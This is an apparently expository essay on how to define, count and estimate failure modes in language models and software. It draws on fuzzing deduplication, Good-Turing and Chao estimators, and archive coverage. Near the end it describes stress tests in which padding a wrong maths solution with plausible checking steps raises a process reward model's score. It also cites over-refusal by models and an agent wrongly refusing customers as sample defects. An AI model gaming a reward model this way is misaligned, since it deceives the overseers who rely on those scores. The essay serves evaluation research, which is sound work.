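A developer who has found several failing conditions will want to know whether they are one problem or several. That depends on the criterion for sameness. Two failures might count as the same mode if they have the same label, satisfy the same minimal conjunction, have the same cause, or disappear after the same repair. Another criterion is that their inputs lie in one connected region, meaning that someone could turn one input into the other in small steps without passing through an input that the model handles correctly. People who use different criteria can count different numbers of modes even if they agree on exactly which inputs fail.

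### One example, several counts

In the earlier example, a model gives incomplete answers to Portuguese queries that ask for a table (A AND B) and to queries in other languages that quote a long document (NOT A AND C). Of the eight possible types of input, four fail:

| Portuguese (A) | Table (B) | Long document (C) | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Missing rows |
| Yes | Yes | No | Missing rows |
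| No | Yes | Yes | Ignored pages |
| No | No | Yes | Ignored pages |

All four failures get the same label if the evaluation records only "incomplete answer", but are split between two labels if it distinguishes missing rows from ignored pages.

Three minimal conjunctions always lead to failure: "A AND B", "NOT A AND C" and "B AND C". The last qualifies because a query that asks for a table and quotes a long document fails in every language, and dropping either descriptor would include some queries that pass. But the shortest complete description needs only the first two, because every query that satisfies "B AND C" also satisfies one of them.

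Whether "B AND C" is a mode of its own is debatable. Its prediction is correct, and a developer can infer from it that translating such a query won't help. But it doesn't correspond to a distinct failure, since the Portuguese queries lose rows and the others lose pages. If the evaluation records these as separate outcomes, "B AND C" leads to each only half the time, so a threshold τ of 80% would exclude it from the list.

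Changing the threshold alone can also change the number of modes. With "incomplete answer" as the outcome and τ at 70%, "asks for a table" qualifies on its own because 75% of such queries fail. "Quotes a long document" also qualifies on its own. None of the three conjunctions is then minimal, so the model has two modes, neither of which involves language.

Two types of input are neighbours if they differ in one descriptor, and failing types belong to the same region if a chain of failing neighbours connects them. Suppose a tester starts with a Portuguese query that asks for a table, adds a long document, translates the query into English and then removes the request for a table. The model fails at every step, so all four types are in one region, although the first and last have no descriptor in common. The two middle types connect them, and both combine a table request with a long document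 ("B AND C"). If the product didn't accept that combination, only the first and last types would remain. They differ in all three descriptors, so they would be two separate regions.

| Criterion | Modes |
|---|---|
| Failing types of input | 4 |
| Same label | 1, or 2 with finer labels |
| Same minimal conjunction | 3 (2 if τ is 70%) |
| Shortest description | 2 |
| Connected region | 1 |
| Same cause | Unknown |
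| Same repair | 2, if tables and documents need separate repairs |

The same pattern of failures can have one cause or several. The training data might have included too few Portuguese tables and, for unrelated reasons, too few long documents in other languages. Or the model might have learned a single tendency to stop early, which shows up differently in different languages.

### When the shortest description is not unique

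Suppose users ask a model questions about attached documents, and each question, document and reply is in either Portuguese or English. Q means the question is in Portuguese, D means the document is in Portuguese, and R means the user wants the reply in Portuguese. The model fails unless all three languages match, so it passes only when Q, D and R are all present or all absent.

Six of the eight combinations fail, and there are six minimal conjunctions, each pairing something in Portuguese with something in English. Three are enough to cover all the failures, but there are two ways to choose them:

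| One description | Another description |
|---|---|
| Q AND NOT D | D AND NOT Q |
| D AND NOT R | R AND NOT D |
| R AND NOT Q | Q AND NOT R |

Both lists cover the same six combinations and are equally short, but they share no conjunctions and group the failures differently. The left-hand list groups a query in which only the question is in Portuguese with one that also requires a Portuguese reply, while the right-hand list groups the same query with one that has a Portuguese document.

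Circuit designers have known about this for decades, because they use the same expressions to describe electronic switches. McCluskey's *Minimization of Boolean Functions* (1956) gives this function and both of its short forms. According to a university teaching slide, *Cyclic Prime Implicant Chart*, which of two such forms is better depends on which terms the rest of the circuit needs. A tester could likewise prefer the list that shares a condition with another failure, but that would be a matter of convenience.

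The ambiguity can't arise when adding a descriptor never turns a failure into a pass. In that case, no minimal conjunction needs a "NOT". If "A AND B" is a minimal conjunction, an input with only those two descriptors fails, so every complete description must include a conjunction that covers it. That conjunction can't require any other descriptor, and it can't require only A or only B, because "A AND B" would then not be minimal. It must therefore be "A AND B". The same argument applies to every minimal conjunction, so the shortest description is unique and contains them all.

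*The minimal hitting set generation problem* (2016) states this result for functions of this kind. *Property-Directed Reachability as Abstract Interpretation in the Monotone Theory* (2021) notes that it also holds if some descriptors only reduce the risk, as long as each descriptor always acts in the same direction. In most fault trees, a broken part never makes the system safer, so engineers can speak of *the* minimal cut sets. In the A, B, C example, Portuguese raises the risk in some cases and lowers it in others, which is why the shortest description omits a minimal conjunction.

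A tester can check for such reversals by looking for any case in which adding a descriptor lowered the failure rate. If there is one, reporting all the minimal conjunctions is safer. That list is longer, with six entries instead of three in the language example, but a given set of descriptors and failures always produces the same list.

### Regions when there are many descriptors

A connected region means less as the tester uses more descriptors. One example is the model that refuses both chemical questions that ask for steps and crime reports that need a summary. If the four properties are separate yes-or-no descriptors, one query can have all of them, such as a request to summarise a news report of a poisoning and explain the chemistry step by step. If the model refuses that query too, the two conditions overlap and form one region. In general, two regions defined by conjunctions stay separate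 only if the conjunctions contradict each other on at least two descriptors.

The tester could instead use two descriptors with several values each, one for topic (chemicals, crime or other) and one for format (steps, summary or other). The two conditions then differ in both topic and format, and neither intermediate combination is a known failure, so they form two regions even though the model hasn't changed.

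Even failures scattered at random will join up if there are enough descriptors. With d yes-or-no descriptors, there are 2ᵈ combinations, and each has d neighbours. Suppose each combination fails independently with probability (1 + ε)/d, for some small positive ε. In *Supercritical Site Percolation on the Hypercube*, Diskin and Krivelevich (2022) restate an older theorem that, for large d, the failures almost certainly include a single giant region of about 2ε × 2ᵈ/d combinations. They prove that the size of every other region is at most proportional to d. With ε at 0.1, the giant region contains about 18% of all failing combinations. According to *Supercritical Site Percolation on Regular Graphs* (2026), a unique giant region also appears in some other networks, including a type of grid called the Hamming torus.

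With 20 descriptors, the threshold 1/d is only 5%. If 10% of combinations fail at random, the average failing combination has two failing neighbours, and 12% have none. Real failures aren't random, but the theorem means that unrelated failures would also form one large connected region, so finding one is weak evidence of a single underlying problem.

Distances have a related problem. Many grouping methods treat two failures as the same if their embeddings are close. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, shows why closeness can lose its meaning. If the coordinates of two random points are independent, the spread of the distances between points, relative to the average distance, is approximately

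σ / (2μ√m)

where m is the number of coordinates, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the squared difference in one coordinate. For coordinates that follow a standard bell curve, this is about 0.71/√m. A common embedding size is 768, which gives a spread of only 2.6%. A cut-off set 5% below the average distance would then join about 2.5% of pairs, while one set 5% above it would join about 97.5%. A small change in the cut-off could turn hundreds of separate modes into one.

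Distances between real embeddings vary more than this because the coordinates are not independent. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) argues that real data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If a set of queries varied in only 20 independent ways, the same formula would give a spread of 16%. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) finds that the contrast between near and far points falls as the number of dimensions grows, but is generally higher when most coordinates are zero. A developer should therefore vary the cut-off to see how much the number of groups changes.

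Using a grid doesn't remove this difficulty. Munshi and colleagues describe Llama-3-8B's 370 failing cells as 370 distinct "niches" in one place and as a single "attraction basin" in another. The number of niches depends partly on the grid's resolution, which is 25 levels per axis. With 50 levels and enough queries, the same area could contain nearly 1,500 niches.

### What is known about decision regions

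It seems researchers could simply measure whether failures form one region or many. The closest work is on the decision regions of image classifiers. A decision region is the set of all inputs that get the same label.

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for paths between images that an early network, CaffeNet, labelled the same way. Their program first tried a straight blend from one image to the other. If the label changed, it shifted the midpoint until it got the right label, then did the same for each half. It found a path for all the sampled pairs, including pairs in which one image showed something else, or was pure noise, and had been altered just enough to get the label. The regions of images sharing a label were connected but not simple in shape. Blends of two images usually kept their label, but blends of five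 or more usually did not.

*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports similar results for correctly classified images of ships. The straight line between two images stayed within the "ship" region for 89% of pairs, and longer routes within the region connected the rest.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, asked whether the regions have holes. They joined sets of four images with the same label into loops and tried to fill each loop with a surface on which every image has that label. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops across six classifiers. The method has limited resolution, and when they tested it on artificial regions with known holes, it detected the larger holes but missed the smallest. When they checked two of the surfaces more densely, 6 of 8,450 points had a different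 label.

Some networks can't have disconnected regions. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves this for networks that narrow from layer to layer and have no hidden layer wider than the input. According to *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018), the proof also requires the weight matrices to have full rank and the activation function to be continuous, always increasing and able to take any value. For such a network, the number of regions reflects its architecture and doesn't indicate how many things are wrong with it.

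These results don't imply that failures are connected. The region for "puma" contains real pumas and other animals that the classifier mistakes for pumas, and only the mistakes are failures. A path between two mistakes may run through correctly labelled pumas, or through blends that show no recognisable animal and so have no correct label. Also, if one region per label meant one mode per label, the criterion would only sort failures by label.

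A further problem with text is that there is no halfway point between two sentences, so a tester has to decide what counts as one step. Even a small step can change the result completely. For example, Haiku always wrongly rejects "Is 2+5=7?" but never does so when 2+5 is in brackets.

Some researchers look for regions in a model's internal activity instead. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) tests whether the internal states behind invented answers cluster around a centre. For the small model Gemma-2-2b, distance from that centre distinguished invented from factual answers moderately well on one question-answering task (a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance), but barely better than chance on summaries (0.51). So whether such a region exists can depend on the task.

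### How descriptors and labels determine the count

If the language example had a fourth descriptor, "the languages don't all match", its six minimal conjunctions would reduce to that single condition. A developer who hasn't thought of that descriptor will see several modes instead of one, and a missing descriptor can also hide a failure.

Yadav (2026) studied this with customer service agents in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*. A language model read an airline's policy document and the agent's list of tools. It extracted 30 requirements, invented 8 customer personas and wrote 90 test scenarios, with an ordinary case, an edge case and a suspicious-looking but legitimate case for each requirement. Yadav then introduced seven defects into the agent, one at a time, and checked whether the pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points, with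 a confidence interval that excluded zero.

The generated tests detected one of the seven defects, and 50 tests written by hand detected none. One defect deleted the airline's 24-hour cancellation rule, which none of the 90 scenarios covered. Another removed the agent's tool for cancelling reservations. All eight of the affected scenarios that had previously passed then failed, but eight out of 90 is less than ten percentage points, too small a change in the overall pass rate to reveal the defect.

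The defect the generated tests detected made the agent always transfer customers to a human. In the hand-written airline tests, it raised the share of conversations with a transfer from 36% to 84%. The generator had descriptors for requirements and personas, but none for whether a conversation ends in a transfer. In a second set of tests, for a retailer, none of the hand-written scenarios were traceable to the transfer rule, yet their pass rate fell by 17 points. Someone sorting these failures by requirement would find them scattered across many cells and might report many modes, even though one reversed instruction caused them all.

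Yadav suggests adding descriptors based on what the agent does, such as whether it transfers the customer, but has not tested them. These descriptors would record the model's own behaviour, so they could not serve as input conditions. The study is also small, with one example of each defect and one run per scenario, and it used the same model as the agent, the customer and the judge.

Descriptors can also divide things in ways that make no practical difference. Chen (2026) describes *Loreley*, a program that keeps different versions of a piece of software in the cells of a grid, and warns that a descriptor may separate versions without separating those that are useful for later edits.

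Labels are unstable too. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analysed a competition in which AI agents handled maintenance tasks for industrial equipment such as chillers. The records contained 36,884 annotated failures, with 999 titles and 3,183 descriptions. The most common title was "Lack of Final Answer", with 3,588 failures. Others included "Incomplete Task Execution", "Lack of Progression" and "Insufficient Task Progression", which may or may not describe different problems.

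To merge similar titles, Patel and colleagues embedded each one and kept joining groups until the average distance between them exceeded 0.35. The largest resulting group, again about missing final answers, contained 3,885 failures, or 11% of the total. They also sorted the failures into broad categories, and the one for completing answers and tasks covered more than 75% of them. The same failures can therefore be counted as 999 modes, a smaller number of merged groups, or one dominant mode with a few minor ones.

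Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the groups depend on the cut-off and the embedding model. Another of their analyses suggests how much the embedding model can matter. They used two embedding models to sort competitors' code into five groups for each of two tracks, planning and execution, then compared the five most typical submissions in each matching pair of groups. Only 6 of 25 were the same for planning and 11 of 25 for execution.

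All these titles describe what agents did on only 22 scenarios. The three hardest in each half of the competition all concerned work orders (records of maintenance jobs), and agents completed fewer than 1% of their attempts at each. "The task concerns work orders" is a much more useful starting point for an input condition than most of the titles, although it still needs testing on new tasks.

### Crashes that stop after the same repair

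Software testers can check such groupings against the facts. Fuzzing tools run a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and save those that make it crash. Since one bug can cause thousands of crashes, the tools try to remove duplicates. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes the main methods. One compares which parts of the code ran before each crash. Another, stack hashing, compares the chain of function calls active at the moment of the crash. A third traces the bad value that caused the crash back to the instruction that produced it.

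Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, measured how well the first two methods work. They treated two crashing inputs as the same bug if one minimal repair stopped both crashes. They had fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a tool that makes names in compiled C++ code readable. Its developers had since fixed most of the bugs. To see which change stopped each crash, they built 812 versions from the tool's history and ran the 57,142 crashing inputs on each one. They used extra error detectors to make sure a bug was gone and hadn't just stopped causing crashes. They also read each change that stopped a crash, and split one large update into five repairs.

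Nine repairs accounted for nearly all the crashes.

| Method | Apparent bugs | Overcount |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 9 | |
| Stack hashes (last three calls) | 595 | 66 times |
| Code that ran | 57,044 | 6,339 times |

Stack hashing also undercounted bugs, because about 16% of the hashes occurred with more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both of their hashes also occurred with other bugs, so a tester who discarded apparent duplicates could have missed it. By contrast, another bug produced 362 different hashes.

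The same method can split one bug into several or merge different bugs, because the right number of calls to compare varies. Suppose a faulty function damages text that then passes through two more functions before the program crashes. Comparing the last three calls identifies the faulty function. Comparing five also includes whatever called it, so one bug looks like several. Comparing two leaves the faulty function out, so another bug that crashes the program at the same place looks identical. Choosing how much detail to include in a failure label involves the same trade-off.

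The miscounting also affected a comparison between two fuzzers. One found many more supposedly unique crashes than the other, a highly significant difference (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in actual bugs was small and not quite significant (p = 0.066).

These figures come from one program, and Klees and colleagues admit that someone else might divide the repairs differently, but no reasonable division would turn nine bugs into 595. Later researchers have remained wary of these shortcuts. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) prefers tests with known bugs, while *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) uses full stack traces but notes that the traces fail when a crash corrupts the stack.

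### Repairing a model that is retrained as a whole

The cxxfilt experiment worked because cxxfilt's developers had fixed the bugs mostly one at a time, by changing a few lines of code. Retraining can change every parameter of a language model, and a new version usually reflects many changes to the training data. If two failures disappear between versions, that doesn't show they were the same, just as two crashes stopping after a complete rewrite of a program wouldn't show they had the same cause.

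The criterion makes more sense when applied to the training data. A developer can change one small set of examples, retrain, and see which failures become rarer. The experiments on false denials of inventions worked this way, and by this standard the denials about Franklin and other real inventors count as one mode. But there was no single minimal repair, since removing some examples, adding others, and leaving out the whole CoCoNot dataset each reduced the denials. Larger repairs tend to merge more failures into one mode, so a developer has to state what kind of repair counts.

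A failure may also become rarer by chance, because two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models. If the refusal rate for chemical questions varies between 14% and 22% when a developer repeats the training unchanged, a fall to 15% after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. The developer would need to compare several runs with the repair to several without it, which is expensive for a large model.

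Repairs may also overlap. Adding harmless questions about poison might stop the model from refusing both chemical questions and crime reports. Adding summaries of violent news might stop it from refusing both crime reports and war novels. Crime reports then share a repair with each of the others, but chemical questions and war novels share none. "Fixed by the same repair" therefore doesn't always divide failures into separate groups, and a developer who forces them into groups must make some arbitrary choices. Reporting how far each repair reduced each failure is more accurate.

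Despite these problems, repairs are the best guide for a developer who can run the experiments, because they show how much separate work remains. Outsiders who can't retrain the model have to rely on minimal conjunctions, and should state the descriptors and the threshold they used.

The criterion is easiest to apply to agents, because developers can change many of their parts without changing the model. The developer in Yadav's experiment could restore the transfer rule, rerun the same scenarios and see which failures stop. But the same change can fix some failures and cause others. When Yadav deleted the 24-hour cancellation rule, the agent did better on the 13 hand-written tasks that involved it, because it had been applying the rule too strictly and refusing customers it should have helped. Restoring the rule would correct the policy but bring those refusals back.

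## Counting modes and estimating how many remain unfound

A developer who has chosen a criterion for telling modes apart still can't count them by checking every possible condition. With k yes-or-no descriptors, a conjunction can require each descriptor, require its absence or ignore it, so there are 3ᵏ conjunctions. Ten descriptors give 59,049 and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Natural-language attributes allow even more combinations, with about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five from a list of 1,000.

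A query with ten of the 1,000 attributes tests 252 five-attribute conjunctions at once. Even so, 102,400 such queries, the number that Rahn and colleagues used, would test at most 26 million of the 8.25 trillion conjunctions, or about 0.0003%. Covering arrays avoid this problem only if failures depend on two or three descriptors at a time.

Most of these conjunctions can't be separate modes, because a minimal conjunction can't contain a shorter one that already leads to the failure. If each of twenty descriptors can only raise the risk, at most 184,756 conjunctions can be minimal at once. The actual number could be five or five thousand, so testers have to estimate it from a sample of failures.

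### What there is to estimate

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the number of modes found so far, the number that exist, and the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next failure belongs to a mode nobody has found. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) relates them with an example from ecology. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would yield. The answer would be the number of species still to find if the trip never ended, or the probability that the next butterfly belonged to a new species if he caught only one.

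The number of unfound modes can be a poor guide to the unseen mass. A model with 1,000 unfound modes that each cause one failure in a million has an unseen mass of 0.1%, while a model with only one unfound mode could have an unseen mass of 5%.

The usual estimate of the unseen mass is named after Good and Turing. According to Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. It is

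f₁ / n

where n is the number of failures and f₁ is the number of singletons, the modes seen exactly once. To see why it works, remove one failure at random and check whether its mode still appears among the others. It doesn't if the mode was a singleton, which has a probability of f₁/n. This is how often a failure turns out to be new compared with n − 1 others, and comparing it with n others makes little difference.

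The statistician Anne Chao's estimate of the total number of modes also uses f₂, the number seen exactly twice:

modes seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose all the rare modes are equally common, and each appears λ times on average in a sample. The numbers of modes seen zero times, once and twice are then roughly in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2, so the number never seen is roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of modes seen once and twice. If some rare modes are much rarer than others, the formula gives too low a number. In general it is a lower bound, although chance can make it too high in a particular sample.

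### The same failures sorted twice

Suppose a tester collects 500 failures from randomly drawn traffic and sorts them into 40 modes. A colleague sorts the same failures more finely, into 90 modes.

| | Coarse sorting | Fine sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Modes seen | 40 | 90 |
| Seen once | 12 | 45 |
| Seen twice | 6 | 15 |
| Estimated unseen mass | 12/500 = 2.4% | 45/500 = 9% |
| Estimated total, at least | 40 + 144/12 = 52 | 90 + 2,025/30 ≈ 158 |

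Both columns describe the same model and the same failures, so the estimates depend on how the tester defines a mode. A claim that a model has "at least 52 failure modes" can't be interpreted without that definition.

Both percentages refer to the next failure, not the next query. If the 500 failures came from 50,000 queries, the overall failure rate is 1%, and the chance that the next query fails in a new way is 0.024% with the coarse sorting and 0.09% with the fine one.

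Merging modes can't raise the Good-Turing estimate, because a merged mode seen once must contain a mode seen once, but it can raise Chao's estimate. If the first tester merges one of the six modes seen twice into a common one, 39 observed modes remain, but the estimated total rises from 52 to 53.4 because the formula now divides by a smaller f₂.

In real data, the definition of a mode can change the estimate much more. Klees and colleagues traced nearly all of 57,142 crashing inputs to nine repairs. The estimated unseen mass is close to zero if each repair defines a mode. But if each distinct set of executed code defines a mode, more than 99% of the inputs are singletons, and the formula predicts that almost every further crash will be new.

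### The limits of small samples

Even with a fixed definition, 500 failures don't pin down the unseen mass very well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the Good-Turing estimate is off by no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 500 failures and 95% confidence, this comes to 23 percentage points, so an estimate of 2.4% guarantees only that the unseen mass is below about 25%. Guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take about 257,000 failures. The guarantee has to hold for any mixture of modes, so the actual error is usually much smaller. Böhme cites a result that the mean squared error is below 1/n, which means a typical error of less than 4.5 points for 500 failures, a limit still nearly twice the estimate.

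In very small samples, a single observation can change the estimate. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers fall into six groups. Eight answers name Saudi Arabia, two groups have two answers each, and three groups have one each. The estimated unseen mass is 3/15 = 20%, close to the 21% assumed for the example. If one of the Saudi Arabia answers had instead named a new country, the estimate would have been 4/15, or 27%.

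Chao's formula adds 2.25 unseen answers to the six already seen, but the example assumes 21 unseen answers, each with a probability of 1%. The formula's result is correct as a lower bound, but it misses almost nine-tenths of the unseen answers. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves an estimate towards 50% when it relies heavily on singletons. They report that this made estimates more stable in small samples, but a developer shouldn't take a figure near 50% as evidence that half of all failures are new.

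A forecast for the next batch of failures is easier to check than a total. For a further sample t times as large as the original, the Good-Toulmin formula predicts this many new modes:

t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

For 50 more failures, t is 0.1, and the formula predicts about one new mode with the coarse sorting and about four with the fine one. The tester can check these predictions by collecting 50 more failures. The formula becomes unstable when t exceeds 1. Other methods can forecast further ahead, but Eriksson explains that once t grows faster than about log n, any forecast needs an extra assumption about how common the rarest modes are. The natural logarithm of 500 is about 6, so forecasts far beyond a few thousand failures need that assumption.

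### Testing software as a survey of species

Böhme brought these estimates from ecology to fuzzing, with program inputs in place of animals. The tester decides what counts as a species. In Böhme's main example, it is a path, meaning the route an input takes through the program's code, combined with whether the program crashes. The fuzzer AFL ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. (The estimated totals for 12 and 24 hours follow from Böhme's figures for the share of paths found.)

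| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Unseen mass | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 5,200 |
| 1 week | 973 million | 5,392 | | | | 5,408 |

No input crashed the program. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the unseen mass is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one. After 24 hours, that chance was below about one in a million, which is more informative than a report of no crashes. This bound applies only to inputs this fuzzer can generate and errors the detection software can recognise.

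The estimated total was less reliable. At 12 hours, it was nearly 1,000 higher than the number of paths found in a week. At 24 hours, it was about 190 lower than the number of paths the fuzzer later found.

Böhme also ran the fuzzer on six programs, ten times each for 100 hours. Nobody knew the true total number of paths in these programs, so Böhme used the estimates at 100 hours as the reference, which makes the test lenient. The average estimate came within 10% of the reference in 12 hours for four programs and in 48 hours for the other two. For the program libxml2, the results at 48 hours imply a total of about 9,900 paths, but runs that continued for 800 hours found an average of 10,846.

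The method requires an input to belong to the same species every time the tester runs it. A language model can meet this condition only if the tester counts the random draw as part of the input. The tester must also identify species correctly, which is hard even in biology. Böhme cites a study in which experts were right only 60% of the time when asked whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee. Errors that create singletons distort the estimate most. If a judge model gives a unique label to each of ten of the 500 failures, all from common modes, the estimated unseen mass rises from 2.4% to 4.4%.

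A single reply can also show several failures, such as leaving out rows and inventing a fact. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the probability that an input reveals any new failure from the expected number of new failures it reveals, which can be higher. If two unfound failures always occur together on one query in 1,000, the probability is one in 1,000, but the expected number is two per 1,000 queries.

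### From a fuzzer's inputs to users

A fuzzer's unseen mass depends on how the fuzzer generates inputs, not on how people use the program. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same fraction, f₁/n, to defects that users run into during a trial release. The paper models defects as colours drawn from an urn, which holds some ordinary colours and a reservoir of colours that never repeat. The most likely size of the reservoir, given the sample, is f₁/n. This estimate assumes that every defect seen once came from the reservoir. Some are ordinary defects that happened to occur once, so the estimate is too high on average.

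The estimate is an upper bound only on average, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true unseen mass 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of individual samples. With 100 encounters, this rose to 89%. The average excess is also small, at most 1/n for n failures, or 0.2 percentage points for 500 failures. A developer who wants a figure that the true risk will rarely exceed has to add a margin for sampling error. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point to existing formulas for this margin.

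The calculation needs a record of every encounter, such as crash reports that the software sends automatically. A public bug tracker often has one entry per defect, no matter how many people encountered it. Counting those entries would make every defect a singleton and the estimate 100%. Complaints to a chat service are also incomplete, because users who believe an invented fact won't report it.

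One defect can also mask another, so the developer needs a new sample after a repair. If a model stops refusing chemical questions, for example, it starts giving answers that nobody has checked, and the old estimate doesn't cover mistakes in them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the estimate needs no correction because a masked defect can't reach more users than the one masking it, but that holds only for the software in its current state.

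### How much use falls where there is little data

The unseen mass of failures doesn't show how thoroughly testers have examined the inputs that passed. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measure this by dividing a system's conditions of use into states, such as "walking, device tilted, moving fast" for a wearable sensor. The blind-spot mass is

B(m) = Σ P(x), summed over states x with fewer than m examples

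where P(x) is the share of use that falls in state x. With m = 1, this is the unseen mass of states. For risk modes, the states could be combinations of descriptors. A natural choice of m would be 29, the number of queries that gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 10% of the time.

Pal and colleagues divided 1,533 recordings from a public dataset into 14 states by activity, then into 44 by adding the sensor's tilt, and into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. Each refinement increased the blind-spot mass. When they divided their own recordings still more finely, about 95% of use fell in states with fewer than five examples. The figure was the same for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code.

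Pal and colleagues take this agreement as evidence of a general property of machine learning systems. It is weak evidence, because dividing the states differently could have changed the figure in either dataset. The sums also use the observed share of each state as P(x), which gives unseen states a probability of zero, so the result for m = 1 is always zero, however much is missing. For larger m, this method gives the same value as a Good-Turing estimate for m − 1, so correcting it would raise the 95% slightly or leave it unchanged.

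A large blind spot is a lack of evidence, not a measured failure rate. Overall accuracy is

(1 − B) × accuracy in supported states + B × accuracy in the others

This limits accuracy only if the model does badly in the states with little data, although Pal and colleagues call it a ceiling on accuracy. If B is 95% and the model is 99% accurate in the supported states, overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 5% to almost 100%. A language model may handle an unfamiliar combination of language and topic well, but the tester doesn't yet know whether it does.

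### When the search changes as it runs

Estimates from singletons assume that each kind of failure keeps the same probability throughout sampling. A search such as SURF breaks this assumption because it draws attributes more often after they have led to failures. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error adaptive bias.

The bias can go in either direction. A search that converges on one condition finds the same mode thousands of times and has few singletons, so the unseen mass appears to be near zero even though most conditions remain untested. An archive keeps only one failure per cell. If each cell counts as a mode, every mode is a singleton, and the estimated unseen mass is 100% no matter how thorough the search was. For much the same reason, Böhme excludes fuzzers that systematically aim for a new path with every input.

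Adaptive searches also make discoveries in bursts. A fuzzer may make little progress until it produces a "magic number", a code that a file must contain before the program will process the rest. In the libjpeg-turbo run, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 shortly before the sixth hour, when the fuzzer suddenly found many more. A search on a language model might similarly find many new modes the first time it tries a new language.

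*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests adapting a correction from ecology, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each observation by one divided by its probability of selection. These probabilities must be known, and weighting can't correct for conditions the search could not have tried. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, examine the idea that the bias is smallest when equal numbers of species have appeared once and twice. Researchers had struggled to test this idea because they didn't know the true totals.

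A separate random sample avoids the problem. Suppose a search has produced a catalogue of modes. The tester stops adding to the catalogue, draws queries at random from real traffic until 100 of them fail, and finds that seven of the failures match no mode in the catalogue. The catalogue therefore misses about 7% of failures in ordinary use, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 14%. Bias in the search doesn't affect this estimate, which comes only from the random sample. If all 100 failures had matched, the tester could be 95% confident that the catalogue misses no more than about 3% of failures.

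The random sample can't replace the search, because it will probably contain none of the rarest failures. It also doesn't show how many modes make up the missing 7%.

### What a full archive can certify

Researchers often report an archive search's coverage, the share of cells it has filled. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, worked out what coverage can guarantee. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, for example to a mathematics problem. Shihab and Afrin used MAP-Elites to look for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score. Their grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five edit types and five edit sizes.

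Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was vulnerable when the total score was the average over all steps, because adding plausible steps that seemed to check the wrong answer could raise the average. The search found 44 successful edits in 10 of the 25 cells with averaging, but only one when the total was the score of the weakest step.

Shihab and Afrin separate three kinds of coverage:

| Coverage | Share of cells in which |
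|---|---|
| Visitation | the search tried at least one valid input |
| Exploit | the search found a failure |
| Robustness | someone has established an upper limit on severity after a repair |

The map of GPT-5-Mini by Munshi and colleagues has a visitation coverage of 72% and an exploit coverage of zero. It doesn't establish any robustness coverage, because failing to find a bad input in a cell doesn't prove that the cell has none.

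Suppose a developer has shown that severity is at most ε in a share ρ of the cells. Severity can then exceed ε in at most 1 − ρ of the cells, and the average severity is at most

ρε + (1 − ρ)u

where u is an upper limit for the remaining cells, including any harm the repair has done there. But ρ alone doesn't limit the worst case, because the one cell left out may be the worst of all. In an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, Shihab and Afrin found that the worst remaining cell still had 95% of the original maximum severity at 82% coverage, and 62% at 96% coverage. With a single cell left, it had 15%.

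Limiting the worst case takes information about distances between inputs. The covering radius r is the greatest distance from any possible input to the nearest one tested. If severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no tested input has a severity above ε, then no input at all has a severity above

ε + L × r

Shihab and Afrin illustrate this with ε = 0.02 and L = 0.46. Testing the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells left the radius at 1 and the limit at 0.48, because at least one type of edit still had no tested cells. Testing all 25 reduced the radius to zero and the limit to 0.02. They don't present these limits as guarantees, since 0.46 is only the steepest change they observed and 25 cells can't represent every possible edit.

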